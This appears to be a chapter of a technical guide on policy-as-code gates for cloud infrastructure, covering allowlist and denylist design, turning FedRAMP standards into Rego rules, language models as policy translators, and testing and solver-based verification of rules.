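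The second benefit depends on how the author writes the allowlist. The same list of types also works in a `deny` rule:

```
deny contains msg if {
  some resource in input.resource_changes
  not resource.type in approved
  msg := sprintf("%v has an unapproved type", [resource.address])
}
```

Both versions block a vector bucket. But if the input path is wrong for HCP Terraform, the `deny` version passes all changes, while the `allow` version blocks them all, so the team finds the error at once.

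### Three premises, three settings

The argument for an allowlist rests on three premises:

1. Nobody can list every harmful change.
2. Somebody can list the acceptable changes.
3. The organisation can bear the cost of blocking acceptable changes that are missing from the list.

The third premise can be put as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that an unlisted change is harmful, H the damage if it is, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper on average when p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B ÷ (B + H). The amounts in this table are invented:

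| Setting | H | B | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable production system | $100,000 | $200 | 0.2% |
| Research account | $1,000 | $200 | 17% |
| Emergency repair | $100,000 | $50,000 | 33% |

The first premise holds in all three settings. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving success would mean showing that the designers had anticipated every threat. But an unforeseen change can do little damage in a research account with no customer data and a spending cap.

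The second premise has some support from production systems. ramimac.me's *Reducing Attack Surface with AWS Allowlisting* (2023) describes how the design-software company Figma restricted its Amazon accounts to approved services and regions. Amazon offered 200 to 300 services at the time. The team could easily list the regions in use, but listing the services was "remarkably challenging". It combined resource inventories, bills, records of when each service was last used, and about a month of activity logs. Tests in a staging environment still found omissions, including rarely used services and features of core services such as automatic scaling.

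Figma eventually removed access to more than 80% of Amazon's services without disrupting production or its engineers' work. This is one company's account of its own success, and a list of services is much coarser than a list of acceptable settings, but it shows that a large company can make a list of allowed services for a running system. AWS advises caution with existing organisations, because a new policy takes effect immediately and the list has to include every service already in use.

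The second premise mostly fails for a research account, since people use the account to try things nobody has listed. Regions are an exception, because attackers often use regions the victim doesn't monitor, while few experiments need a particular region. A research account could therefore have an allowlist for regions and a denylist for everything else.

The second and third premises are less likely to hold in an emergency. An allowlist compiled from a month of ordinary activity tends to omit operations that engineers need only during an outage, such as restoring a backup in another region. Blocking one of these could prolong the outage. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with an alarmed emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The equivalent in a gate is an override that works immediately and alerts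 the security team.

Blocking can do a lot of harm in production too, because services depend on each other. Google Cloud's *Restrict service usage* warns that blocking Compute Engine, its server service, also blocks its Kubernetes service. A policy that limits who may launch servers on AWS can stop other AWS services from launching the ones they need, according to AWS's *How do I allow EKS Auto Mode, ECS Managed Instances, and Lambda*. B is then much larger than the harm from delaying one engineer.

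### Policies that deny by default and still pass the unforeseen

The scoring policy in Open Policy Agent's Terraform tutorial begins with `default authz := false`, but resource types without a weight score 0, so a plan that creates vector buckets passes. The policy also has a condition on access permissions, but it matches only the exact type `aws_iam`, whereas the Amazon provider uses names such as `aws_iam_role` and `aws_iam_policy`. A plan whose only change is to give a role every permission therefore also scores 0 and passes. How a policy treats an unforeseen change depends on the conditions that make `authz` true, so a reader has to check those rather than the default.

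Amazon's service control policies, which limit what the accounts in an organisation may do, can mislead in a similar way. They usually start as an empty denylist, because Amazon attaches FullAWSAccess, a policy that allows everything, to the organisation and to each account and group of accounts within it. AWS's *SCP evaluation* nevertheless describes the model as "deny-by-default". If administrators replace FullAWSAccess with a list of allowed services, Amazon blocks new services until somebody adds them.

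The word "Deny" in a statement doesn't settle the matter either. Statements can apply to listed operations or to everything except listed operations:

| Statement | Effect on an operation that Amazon adds later |
|---|---|
| Deny the listed operations | Doesn't block it |
| Deny everything except the listed operations | Blocks it |
| Allow the listed operations | Doesn't allow it, unless a wildcard matches |
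| Allow everything except the listed operations | Allows it |

AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* gives an example from Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models from several companies. An older policy denied models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Meta, so a model from any other company passed until an administrator added that company to the denylist. The replacement denies every model except those whose names begin with `amazon.`. It is written as a denial but works as an allowlist of suppliers, so it will also pass any model Amazon releases later.

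### Approved types with unrestricted settings

An allowlist restricts only the properties that its conditions test. The allowlist of three types at the start of this section includes `aws_security_group` but does not check ports or addresses, so it passes a security group that opens the remote-login port to the whole internet.

Lists of approved modules have the same gap. HashiCorp's *module_policy* gives a sample policy that accepts modules only from three sources. Open Policy Agent's tutorial calls a public module for security groups and passes it the address range `0.0.0.0/0`. Approving that module's source would not limit the addresses. HashiCorp tells authors to write separate policies for the resources inside modules.

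One of the three approved sources is `./modules/networking`, a folder in the same repository as the rest of the configuration. An engineer can edit the module and call it in the same change, and its source will still be approved. HashiCorp's examples also require a minimum version, which works as a denylist of old versions and accepts every future release.

A provider rule restricts only the providers in its scope. HashiCorp's *provider_policy* shows a rule for `aws` that accepts only HashiCorp's official Amazon provider but doesn't limit providers for other services. A second example applies to `*`, meaning every provider, and accepts only those from listed publishers. A Terraform resource policy that applies to `*` still checks only creations and updates unless its author adds deletions.

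### What cloud platforms recommend

AWS recommends explicit denials in most cases. In its guidance on using organisations for security, AWS gives lower maintenance as one reason, because administrators don't have to update the denials when Amazon adds services. The denials save this work by letting new services through without anyone deciding whether to allow them.

AWS's other reason is stronger. Permissions on Amazon's cloud combine across levels, from the whole organisation down to the account:

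permitted = (what every level allows) − (what any level denies)

Allow statements at the same level add up. If one policy allows servers only in Frankfurt and a colleague attaches another that allows all server operations, the Frankfurt limit disappears. An Allow statement cannot cancel a Deny statement. AWS's *Identity Guide* recommends denials because each one works independently of the others. A denial with listed exceptions, like the one for Bedrock, keeps that advantage and still blocks most things added later.

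Google Cloud administrators can restrict services with either an allowlist or a denylist. They can first run the restriction in dry-run mode, which logs violations without blocking them. Figma had no such mode for Amazon's policies in 2023, which is partly why it tested them in staging. Google's restriction doesn't apply to some essential services, including those for access permissions and logging, even when administrators use an allowlist.

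Kubernetes uses both forms. Its own permission system contains grants but no denials, so a user can do nothing until a role allows it. Kyverno and Gatekeeper normally let a request pass if it matches no rule, and authors specify which kinds of object each rule covers. An add-on can define new kinds of object that the existing rules don't cover. A rule that permits images only from `registry.example.com/` is an allowlist of image sources, but only for the kinds of object its author applied it to.

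### Sending the remaining changes to a person

A gate doesn't have to pass or block every unlisted change. It can block changes in D, pass those in A that are not also in D, and send the rest to a person. In Rego, given a `deny` set and a rule named `routine`, the decision looks like this:

```
default decision := "review"

decision := "block" if {
  count(deny) > 0
} else := "pass" if {
  routine
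}
```

OPA checks for known dangers first, so an approved pattern can't cancel a denial. A plan with nine routine changes and one unfamiliar one goes to review if `routine` requires every entry to match an approved pattern.

The approved patterns should be narrow. This one accepts an update that changes only tags:

```
tag_edit(resource) if {
  resource.change.actions == ["update"]
  labels := {"tags", "tags_all"}
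  before := object.remove(resource.change.before, labels)
  after := object.remove(resource.change.after, labels)
  before == after
}
```

The function removes the two tag fields and compares everything else. If any other setting differs, even one added in a later version of the provider, the pattern doesn't match. An existing value that becomes unknown is missing from `after`, so it also prevents a match, and the change goes to a person.

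But tag changes are not always harmless, because companies can base permissions on tags. In one of Google Cloud's examples, developers can use a database service only in projects with the tag `sqlAdmin=enabled`. The pattern should leave out tags that grant access.

Google's example also requires a human decision before access, because somebody has to attach the tag first. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, this is a "prescript", a rule that must be followed before access and that lets a person judge whether the access is needed. In Terraform policy, a team can get a similar result by making rules against known dangers mandatory and the allowlist overridable. HashiCorp's *Policy examples* uses the overridable level for a rule that keeps audit logs private, since an organisation might want to publish some of them.

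Reviewing a change makes sense when it costs less than either passing or blocking it. For the production system in the table above, if an unlisted change has a 1% chance of being harmful, passing it costs $1,000 on average and blocking it costs $198, so a $50 review is the cheapest choice if the reviewer judges correctly. In the research account, passing the same change costs only $10 on average, so a $50 review isn't worthwhile.

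These sums become less favourable if reviewers have so many changes to read that they approve them without looking closely. A team can reduce the number of reviews by adding allowlist patterns for changes that reviewers repeatedly approve, provided that each pattern covers only what the reviewers saw. If they approved ten security groups that accept traffic only from the company's own network, the pattern should limit traffic to that address range. Allowing the whole type `aws_security_group` would let an eleventh group open the remote-login port to the internet without a review.

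## Turning written standards into machine-checkable rules

Many rules in a gate start as sentences in a published security standard. These standards are meant for human readers, so someone has to translate each sentence into conditions a program can test, and the sentence rarely specifies every condition.

### From a sentence to a rule

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Its *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires providers to persistently review their systems to ensure they are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". FedRAMP links this requirement to several controls in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency NIST, including one titled "Deny by Default — Allow by Exception".

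Suppose a company on Amazon's cloud uses the private addresses in 10.0.0.0/8 for its own network and also runs a public website. Its security team might write this rule:

```
package network

deny contains msg if {
  some resource in input.resource_changes
  resource.type == "aws_security_group"
  some entry in resource.change.after.ingress
  some source in entry.cidr_blocks
  not net.cidr_contains("10.0.0.0/8", source)
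  not web_traffic(entry)
  msg := sprintf("%v accepts traffic from %v", [resource.address, source])
}

web_traffic(entry) if {
  entry.protocol == "tcp"
  entry.from_port == entry.to_port
  entry.from_port in {80, 443}
}
```

The function `net.cidr_contains` tests whether one address range lies inside another. The rule blocks any security group that accepts traffic from outside the company's network, except on the two standard web ports. It allows the public load balancer `lb` from Verdet and colleagues' example but blocks a group that opens port 22 to the internet.

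The team had to interpret the requirement at every step:

| Step | The team's choice | What the requirement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Security groups | Whether to check other firewalls and load balancers too |
| Fields | Source, protocol and port of inbound traffic | What to do about outbound traffic |
| Threshold | Every address outside 10.0.0.0/8 is external | Whether traffic inside the network also needs limits |
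| Exceptions | Ports 80 and 443 | Which servers the public should reach |
| Timing | Whenever somebody proposes a change | How often a "persistent" review takes place |

Some of the gaps in this rule are mistakes. It doesn't check firewall entries that engineers declare as a separate Terraform resource, `aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule`. It also doesn't check the field for IPv6, the newer internet address system, so a group open to every IPv6 address passes. Other versions of the rule can miss other cases. A rule that looks only for `0.0.0.0/0` passes a group that lists `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1`, which together cover the same addresses. A rule that checks whether 22 lies between the two port fields passes a group that opens all ports with the protocol setting `-1`, because Terraform requires both fields to be 0 for that setting.

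The remaining choices require judgment, because even an expert could not look up the answers. The team left out outbound traffic, which is half of the requirement. It may have good reason, because servers often fetch updates from addresses that nobody can list in advance. But another team might limit outbound traffic from its databases and consider that appropriate.

### Requirements with and without a definite answer

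Some requirements can be translated fully into machine-checkable rules. The FedRAMP (2026) certification rules require providers to supply certain information as JSON files that are valid against a published schema, which formally describes the fields a file must contain. Any two correct validators will give the same result for every file. The rules also require most applicants to have an independent assessment from the previous three months, which a program can check by comparing two dates.

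A file can match the schema and still be wrong. If a provider leaves a database out of its inventory, schema validation can't detect the omission. A separate FedRAMP rule makes providers responsible for the accuracy and completeness of what they submit.

At the other extreme, FedRAMP requires that each user or device "can only access the resources they need". As with the backup program's role described earlier, what a user needs depends on the job and can't be determined from any field in the plan.

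For cases in between, many SP 800-53 controls contain blanks, called organisation-defined parameters. AC-7, the control on failed logins, leaves blank how many attempts a user gets and over what period. Once a company writes "3 attempts in 15 minutes", that part of the control translates fully. FedRAMP requires providers on its older certification route, Rev5, to fill in all the blanks and record the values, so an assessor can see and question the decision. The word "appropriately" has no such blank, so the decision to exempt ports 80 and 443 may exist only in a Rego file, where the people responsible for compliance may never see it.

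### OSCAL and automated evidence in FedRAMP

NIST and FedRAMP developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) to replace security plans written in word processors. It is a set of standard data formats for control catalogues, security plans and assessment results. A cut-down entry for AC-7 might look like this:

```
{
  "control-id": "ac-7",
  "set-parameters": [
    { "param-id": "ac-07_odp.01", "values": ["3"] }
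  ],
  "by-components": [
    { "description": "The login service locks the account." }
  ]
}
```

A program can find the value 3 and compare it with the setting on the login service, but the description is still prose. OSCAL records which control applies and how the provider claims to meet it. Somebody still has to write the rule that tests the claim.

Few providers adopted OSCAL. In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP reported that it had processed more than 100 Rev5 authorisations in 2025 without receiving one in OSCAL. The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) lists feedback that the format is technically viable but too complex, that it has too few tools, and that its flexibility creates ambiguity.

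The January proposal would have required machine-readable packages from all Rev5 providers. Most public comments expressed deep concern. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) limited the full requirement to Class D, the most demanding of four certification classes, with deadlines in 2027. Providers in the other classes may submit most of their material as semi-structured text.

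FedRAMP's newer route, called 20x, depends much more on automation. Its requirements are the Key Security Indicators, including the one on network traffic, and the number of automated checks for each indicator rises with the class:

| Class | Automated checks for each indicator |
|---|---|
| A | Optional |
| B | At least 1 recommended |
| C | At least 2 required |
| D | At least 4 required |

There is little experience with these requirements so far. The first pilot phase produced 12 authorisations from 26 submissions, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *FedRAMP Signals Acceleration of Requirements for Machine-Readable Packages in the Rev5 Process*. FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full Class C certification on 2 November 2026, and Class D is still in pilot.

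FedRAMP's own rules are now machine-readable too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that the data files on GitHub are the authoritative version and the web pages are only a reference copy. A program can look up the network requirement in those files by its identifier, KSI-CNA-RNT, but the identifier does not define "appropriately".

### Passing the rule and meeting the standard

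If the company opens an administration page for its customer database to the internet on port 443, the change passes the Rego rule, although few assessors would call the configuration appropriate. The rule also blocks a change that lets a payment partner connect from one fixed public address on port 8443, even though allowing this probably meets the standard.

FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) separates verification from validation. For each indicator, a provider must verify that its measures demonstrate the indicator and that its automation is accurate and sufficient, and validate that the measures are in place and working. A gate's log helps with validation because it shows that the rule ran and what it decided. Passing runs don't help with verification, which concerns whether the rule correctly translates the written standard. A provider can leave an indicator unmet if it explains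 the reason and the resulting risk to customers, so a failed check doesn't always mean that a service loses its certification.

This concern is older than policy as code. FedRAMP's January proposal quotes a 1990 NIST review of federal security plans, whose reviewers could not tell whether the plans were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". Passing checks can raise the same doubt if nobody has examined what they test.

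### Language models as translators

Writing Rego takes practice, so researchers have tried handing the translation to language models. Romeo, Arena and colleagues (2025), in *ARPACCINO*, describe a system that takes a policy in plain English and works in a loop:

1. The model looks up Rego's documentation and writes a rule.
2. OPA checks the syntax, and a human expert accepts or rejects the meaning. If either finds a fault, the model tries again.
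3. The system runs `terraform plan` and evaluates the accepted rule on the result.
4. If the plan breaks the rule, the model edits the Terraform files and the system plans again.

The researchers gave three models five policies of increasing difficulty, all for the same infrastructure. The table shows how many of the five rules were correct in both syntax and meaning:

| Model | Model alone | With documentation | Full system |
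|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Even with documentation, the two weaker models made syntax errors in every rule. They succeeded only when they could run tools and correct their mistakes. Editing the infrastructure was harder for GPT-4o, which fixed only one of the three configurations that needed changes. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Sonnet 4 already needed no help, so syntax is probably no longer much of an obstacle.

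The scores for meaning are weaker evidence because they cover only five policies and because the expert's verdict is part of the full system's loop. The paper's sample rule also shows how easily a fault can go unnoticed. The policy allows only virtual machines with four cores, but the rule checks only those listed under `planned_values.root_module.resources`. Terraform lists machines declared inside a module under `child_modules`, so a two-core machine in a module would pass.

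Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured what goes wrong when a program enforces rules exactly as a model wrote them. Their compiler turns a company's written policy into a gate on a customer-service agent's tool calls. The model reads the policy five times and proposes rules, choosing each condition from a fixed list prepared by a person. Ordinary code then checks these rules for defects without consulting the policy text, and a majority vote removes rules that too few of the five readings produced.

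The code repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules (37%) for an airline's policy and 7 of 53 (13%) for a retailer's. The retailer's instruction to authenticate the customer first had become a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have started. Other rules tested an argument that the tool doesn't have. A stronger model made the same kinds of mistakes, and one of its rules would have refused every call in the airline test.

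These checks can't detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. In one trial, a telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

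The finished gates worked well on the policies' main clauses. Among calls that changed data, the share that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. About half of the retailer's remaining violations involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

### Deny rules that block what the policy permits

A sentence that is correct in its own section of a policy document can be wrong as a rule for the whole organisation. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) measured how often this happens, using five public access-control policies that exist both as prose and as formal rules. One author and three language models wrote deny clauses from the prose, and a program then compared each clause with every possible request, up to 794,250 per policy.

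One sentence allows only the sales department to send, view or search invoices. The obvious translation denies those actions to everyone else. But a different rule in the same policy lets auditors read invoices, so the clause blocks people whom the policy permits. The table covers clauses based on explicit restrictions like this one. Its last column shows what would happen if all of a writer's deny clauses went into force unchecked; the two figures are for the two policies that contain such restrictions:

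| Writer | Clauses that block a permitted request | Share of permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 16 of 23 (70%) | 52% and 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 (50%) | 16% and 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 (58%) | 27% and 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 (66%) | 70% and 78% |

The last column shows that the problem is large, though the middle column alone would exaggerate it, because a clause counts as faulty if it blocks even one permitted request. In 97% of the wrongly blocked cases, the permission came from a rule other than the one the writer was translating. Limiting each clause to the part of the organisation named in its section heading fixed only 11 of 79 faulty clauses.

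The opposite fault is a vacuous rule, which can never fire. Of the 113 clauses the language models wrote, 12 matched no possible request. One sentence in the prose restricts "registered private receivers", but every private receiver in the data is unregistered. Mismatched names also produce vacuous rules, as with the `aws_iam` condition in Open Policy Agent's tutorial. A vacuous rule blocks nothing that the policy permits, so a team that checks only for wrongful blocks will approve it.

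Two policies about documents and work orders are a narrow basis for predicting error rates on cloud standards, but the same problem could easily occur there. One section of a company's policy might allow only the network team to change firewalls, while another lets the on-call engineer change them during an outage. A gate built from the first section alone would block the engineer's emergency repair.

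### Ambiguity that survives translation

Romeo and colleagues argue that the difficulty of policy languages holds back policy as code, and that language models can remove this difficulty. They are probably right that models can remove it. Their results suggest that a good model can write valid Rego without help, and a team that once needed a specialist for each rule can now get a draft in minutes.

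The model can't extract a decision from the text if the policy's writers never made one. The airline's policy in the NOMOS experiment requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. If the agent announces three changes and the customer answers "yes" once, the policy doesn't specify whether that covers all three. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of the unprotected agent's calls broke the policy if each change needs its own confirmation, and 36.8% did if one answer covers the announced batch. When they asked another language model to judge a sample of calls, it disagreed with their checking program 77 times, and 43 of those disagreements were about how to read the confirmation clause.

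Taking the majority answer from several models helps with random errors, but not with a misreading that the models share. In Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's audit, every clause translated from 15 of the sentences was faulty, whether a human or a machine wrote it, so a majority vote would have approved those errors.

The audit could expose them because each policy also had a formal version to compare with the clauses. FedRAMP's requirement on network traffic has no formal version, so no program can count the appropriate connections that the company's Rego rule would block. The policy's owner has to decide which connections are appropriate, and a model can make that easier by finding changes that one reading of the requirement would allow and another would block. The owner may not be able to judge a call to `net.cidr_contains`, but can say whether the payment partner should get through on port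 8443 and whether the database's administration page should be open to the public internet.

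## Testing and proving that a rule does what its author meant

Even when a policy's owner has settled how to read a standard, the code can fail to do what the owner decided. The Terraform tutorial from Open Policy Agent contains an example. Besides limiting a plan's score, its author wanted the policy to refuse any plan that changes IAM, Amazon's system of access permissions. In condensed form, the relevant lines are:

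```
authz if {
  score < blast_radius
  not touches_iam
}

touches_iam if {
  some resource in input.resource_changes
  resource.type == "aws_iam"
}
```

Because the real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`, `touches_iam` never fires and `not touches_iam` always succeeds. The rule is vacuous.

A vacuous rule is hard to notice because it gives the right answer for every harmless change. If a team tests this policy on ten plans that leave permissions alone, all ten pass. The tutorial also includes a plan that the policy refuses, but only because the score is too high, and that plan doesn't touch permissions either.

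### Tests that must fail, and for the right reason

OPA includes a test framework, which Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* introduces. Authors write the tests in Rego. This one expects the policy to refuse a new role:

```
test_new_role_is_refused if {
  not authz with input as {"resource_changes": [{
    "type": "aws_iam_role",
    "change": {"actions": ["create"]}
  }]}
}
```

`with input as` replaces the real plan with the one in the test. The policy authorises this plan, so the test fails and exposes the error. But an author who believes the type is `aws_iam` will probably write that name in the test too, and the test will then pass. It is safer to declare a role in a scratch configuration, let Terraform produce the plan, and copy the JSON into the test.

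Tests that must pass matter just as much. Replacing the comparison with `startswith(resource.type, "aws_iam_")` corrects the name, but the policy then refuses every plan for a configuration that contains a role, because `resource_changes` also lists unchanged resources. A test with an unchanged role would reveal this before it blocked anyone's work. The following version handles both cases:

```
touches_iam if {
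  some resource in input.resource_changes
  startswith(resource.type, "aws_iam_")
  some action in resource.change.actions
  action in {"create", "update", "delete"}
}
```

Terraform policy has its own test files. An example from HashiCorp tests two policies for disks: every disk must be encrypted, and an encrypted disk must use an approved key. One case that must fail is an unencrypted disk. In shortened form, with a different name and size, it looks like this:

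```
resource "aws_ebs_volume" "plain_disk" {
  expect_failure = true
  attrs = {
    encrypted = false
    size      = 20
  }
}
```

With `expect_failure = true`, `tfpolicy test` reports a pass for this case only if the disk violates a policy, but the case doesn't specify which one. HashiCorp's key policy skips unencrypted disks, so this disk can violate only the encryption policy. If the key policy covered all disks, this one would probably violate it too, because it has no key. The test would then still pass if somebody deleted the encryption policy. The tutorial's oversized plan is useless as a test of the permissions rule for the same reason.

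Tests also need to cover extreme cases, such as a missing field. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kubernetes rule that requires the labels "app", "env" and "owner" on every pod (a group of containers that run together). The rule blocks a pod that has only two of the three labels, so an author who tests it by removing one label will think it works. But if a pod has no labels field at all, the path to the labels is undefined, OPA stops evaluating the rule, and the pod passes.

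Zhang and colleagues collected 1,159 faults that developers had fixed in public Rego files. OPA's `check` command, which looks for errors without running tests, rejects most of the faulty versions, but 196 (17%) pass it and fail a test. The true share of faults that need a test to detect them is probably higher, because the researchers classified each fault by the first error that appeared, and in 698 cases repairing that error exposed another kind of error. They also kept only faults that made a check or a test fail, which excluded vacuous rules that no test exercises.

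Many teams don't seem to run even their policy language's own validator. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 228 public repositories that use the policy languages Rego, Cedar or OpenFGA. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the policies failed their language's validator, though some of the Rego failures may be due only to syntax that newer versions of OPA reject.

### Coverage and mutation testing

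Coverage measures how much of a policy the tests run. Ten harmless plans give `touches_iam` full line coverage, the simplest measure, because OPA evaluates both of its lines each time. A stricter measure, which counts a rule only if it has succeeded at least once, would leave `touches_iam` uncovered because none of these plans makes it succeed.

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would notice a fault. A program makes small alterations to the policy, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If every test still gives the expected result, the mutant survives, and the tests have a gap. The table applies this to the tutorial's original policy and its two plans, which score 11 and 31 against a limit of 30:

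| Version of the policy | Plan scoring 11 | Plan scoring 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | passes | fails |
| Without `score < blast_radius` | passes | passes |
| With `<=` in place of `<` | passes | fails |
| Without `not touches_iam` | passes | fails |

The two plans expose only the missing score limit. A plan that scores exactly 30, such as one that creates three server groups, would expose the change to `<=`. But no real plan can expose the removal of `not touches_iam`, because that condition never affects the result. A mutant that nobody can find a test for is a useful sign of a vacuous rule. Once the team corrects the type name, the test with the new role also exposes the removal of `not touches_iam`.

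Tests with high coverage can still fail to detect faulty rules. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) compared tools that generate tests for medical data rules, using 2,279 mutants (deliberately altered rules). Two of the tools ran the same number of rules, but one tool's tests detected 96% of the altered validation rules and all of the altered aggregation rules, while the other's detected none, probably because it kept too few tests.

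The number of tests is also a poor guide to how well they check a rule. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes a rule layer for AI agents with 43 tests. The tests caught all five of the alterations tried, but one alteration made 15 tests fail and two others made only two fail. According to the paper, five alterations are too few to show that the tests are adequate.

Tools can also generate tests from the policy itself, as *ReATest* proposes for Rego. These tests can show when a later edit changes a decision, but they are poor at finding existing faults because their expected answers come from the same policy. A tool that tried a new role on the tutorial's policy would record "authorised" as the correct answer, and the test would fail when somebody repaired the rule. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) warns of this problem.

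Mostofa and colleagues had one language model write a policy from a program's code and documentation, and a different model write the tests from the same material. Their reviewers judged 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample of 390 tests correct. The generated Rego policies gave the expected answer in 76.3% to 80.2% of the tests, and each disagreement identifies a specific request that a person can examine. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have misread the same sentence.

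### Replaying past plans

A team can also replay a new rule on plans that it has already applied. If engineers changed roles forty times last year and `touches_iam` fires on none of those plans, the rule is broken. Replay also reveals rules that block too much, as it did with the telecom rule on payment requests. When a team edits an existing rule, it can replay both versions and read only the plans where their results differ.

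Past plans seldom contain the changes a gate most needs to stop. If nobody has ever tried to open the customer database to the internet, replaying them can't show whether the rule would block it. The team can add such cases by changing one value in a real plan, for example setting an address range to `0.0.0.0/0`. Saved plans can contain passwords, so the archive needs as much protection as the state file.

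### Searching for a counterexample

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, but a solver can cover every possible input if the rule translates into logic. The rule's author states a property that should always hold, and the solver searches for an input that violates it.

Take a plan that changes one resource. Let s be the plan's score and t the resource's type. The tutorial's policy has two conditions:

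pass = (s < 30) and (t ≠ "aws_iam")

The property is that no plan passes if it changes permissions, so a violation is a plan that passes and whose type begins with `aws_iam_`:

(s < 30) and (t ≠ "aws_iam") and (t begins with "aws_iam_")

The values s = 0 and t = "aws_iam_role" satisfy all three parts, so the property is false, and the solver returns them as a counterexample. With the corrected rule, the search becomes:

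(s < 30) and not (t begins with "aws_iam_") and (t begins with "aws_iam_")

The last two parts contradict each other, so no values can satisfy the formula. This proves the property for every score and every type name.

Programs that do this are called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, and Z3 is a widely used one. The solver first treats each comparison as true or false and looks for a combination that makes the whole formula true. It then uses specialised procedures for numbers and text to check whether that combination is possible. Each contradiction it finds rules out a whole class of inputs, so it doesn't have to try them one by one.

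A solver may not detect that the original rule is vacuous. It will report that `touches_iam` can fire, with t = "aws_iam", because nothing in the formula excludes that name. To detect the problem, it needs the list of types that exist. `terraform providers schema -json` exports this list, and a short script that compares it with the type names in the rules would have found the tutorial's mistake without a solver.

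Solvers can also compare two versions of a rule. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a tool for this in the Common Expression Language, which Kubernetes uses for some of its admission rules. In Google's example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production only:

```
(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
```

Suppose someone shortens the rule to `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new rule also allows port 443 outside production, and the solver returns that case. The tool reports "inconclusive" if the answer depends on a custom function it can't translate. *Tether* (2026) extends this kind of proof to policies that govern sequences of actions by AI agents.

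### ControlsDSL at Amazon

The most detailed account of solver-checked configuration rules in production comes from Alair, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ControlsDSL*. Amazon runs compliance checks on its customers' cloud resources and used to write them in general languages such as Python and Java. ControlsDSL is a small language for the same job, with restrictions that keep every rule translatable into logic:

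| Restriction | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A loop can only test whether every item, or some item, in a list meets a named condition | Keeps the generated descriptions readable |
| A condition can't refer to itself, even indirectly | Guarantees that the analysis ends |
| A rule can't compare whole objects | Prevents failures when Amazon adds a field |
| There is no general "not", and a comparison with a missing field is false | Makes missing evidence count against the resource |

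Rego's `deny` rules tend instead to pass the resource wrongly. ControlsDSL also takes the permitted fields from Amazon's descriptions of each resource type, so a misspelt field name causes an error before the rule runs.

The tool generates scenarios from each rule that describe every route through the rule and its result. In the paper's sample rule, a security group must not accept traffic from the whole internet. In the two main scenarios, either every inbound entry is safe and the group complies, or some entry is unsafe and it doesn't. Further scenarios define "safe". An address range fails if it equals `0.0.0.0/0` and otherwise passes. Alair and colleagues prove that every valid input fits exactly one scenario and gets the result stated in that scenario. An engineer can therefore check the rule by reading the scenarios, though the researchers haven't tested how well engineers do this.

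The solver removes scenarios that contradict themselves, such as one that needs a name to be "dev-instance" and also to begin with "prod-". For each remaining scenario it produces a concrete input, which becomes a test. Amazon had 397 of these rules in use, and 86 of them replaced older Python or Java versions. For those 86:

| | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenarios per rule | 6 | 179 |
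| Generated tests per rule | 30 | 2,406 |
| Solver time per rule | 20 milliseconds | about 24 minutes |

The solver discarded 142 of the 1,279 main scenarios as impossible. For one rule, half the scenarios were impossible, and without the solver an engineer would have had to dismiss 70 of them by hand.

To check the replacements, the team also translated the Python and Java versions into logic and had the solver look for an input on which the old and new rules gave different results. The solver found several kinds of discrepancy, but the paper gives no count. Python treats an empty list, an empty string and the number 0 as false, which the new rules had to spell out. One old rule assumed that a list of identifiers never contained duplicates. The solver produced a list that did, so the team wrote the assumption into the rule. They resolved all these differences before the new rules went live.

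The rules run more than a billion times a day, which is strong evidence that the method works at scale. It doesn't show how many errors the method prevents compared with ordinary testing. ControlsDSL is not open source, and Alair and colleagues list infrastructure as code as future work, so teams can't yet use it on Terraform plans.

### Zelkova and Cedar

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an Amazon tool that uses solvers to analyze access policies. Zelkova checks whether one policy allows anything that another doesn't, so a customer can write the intended limit as a policy and compare the actual policy with it.

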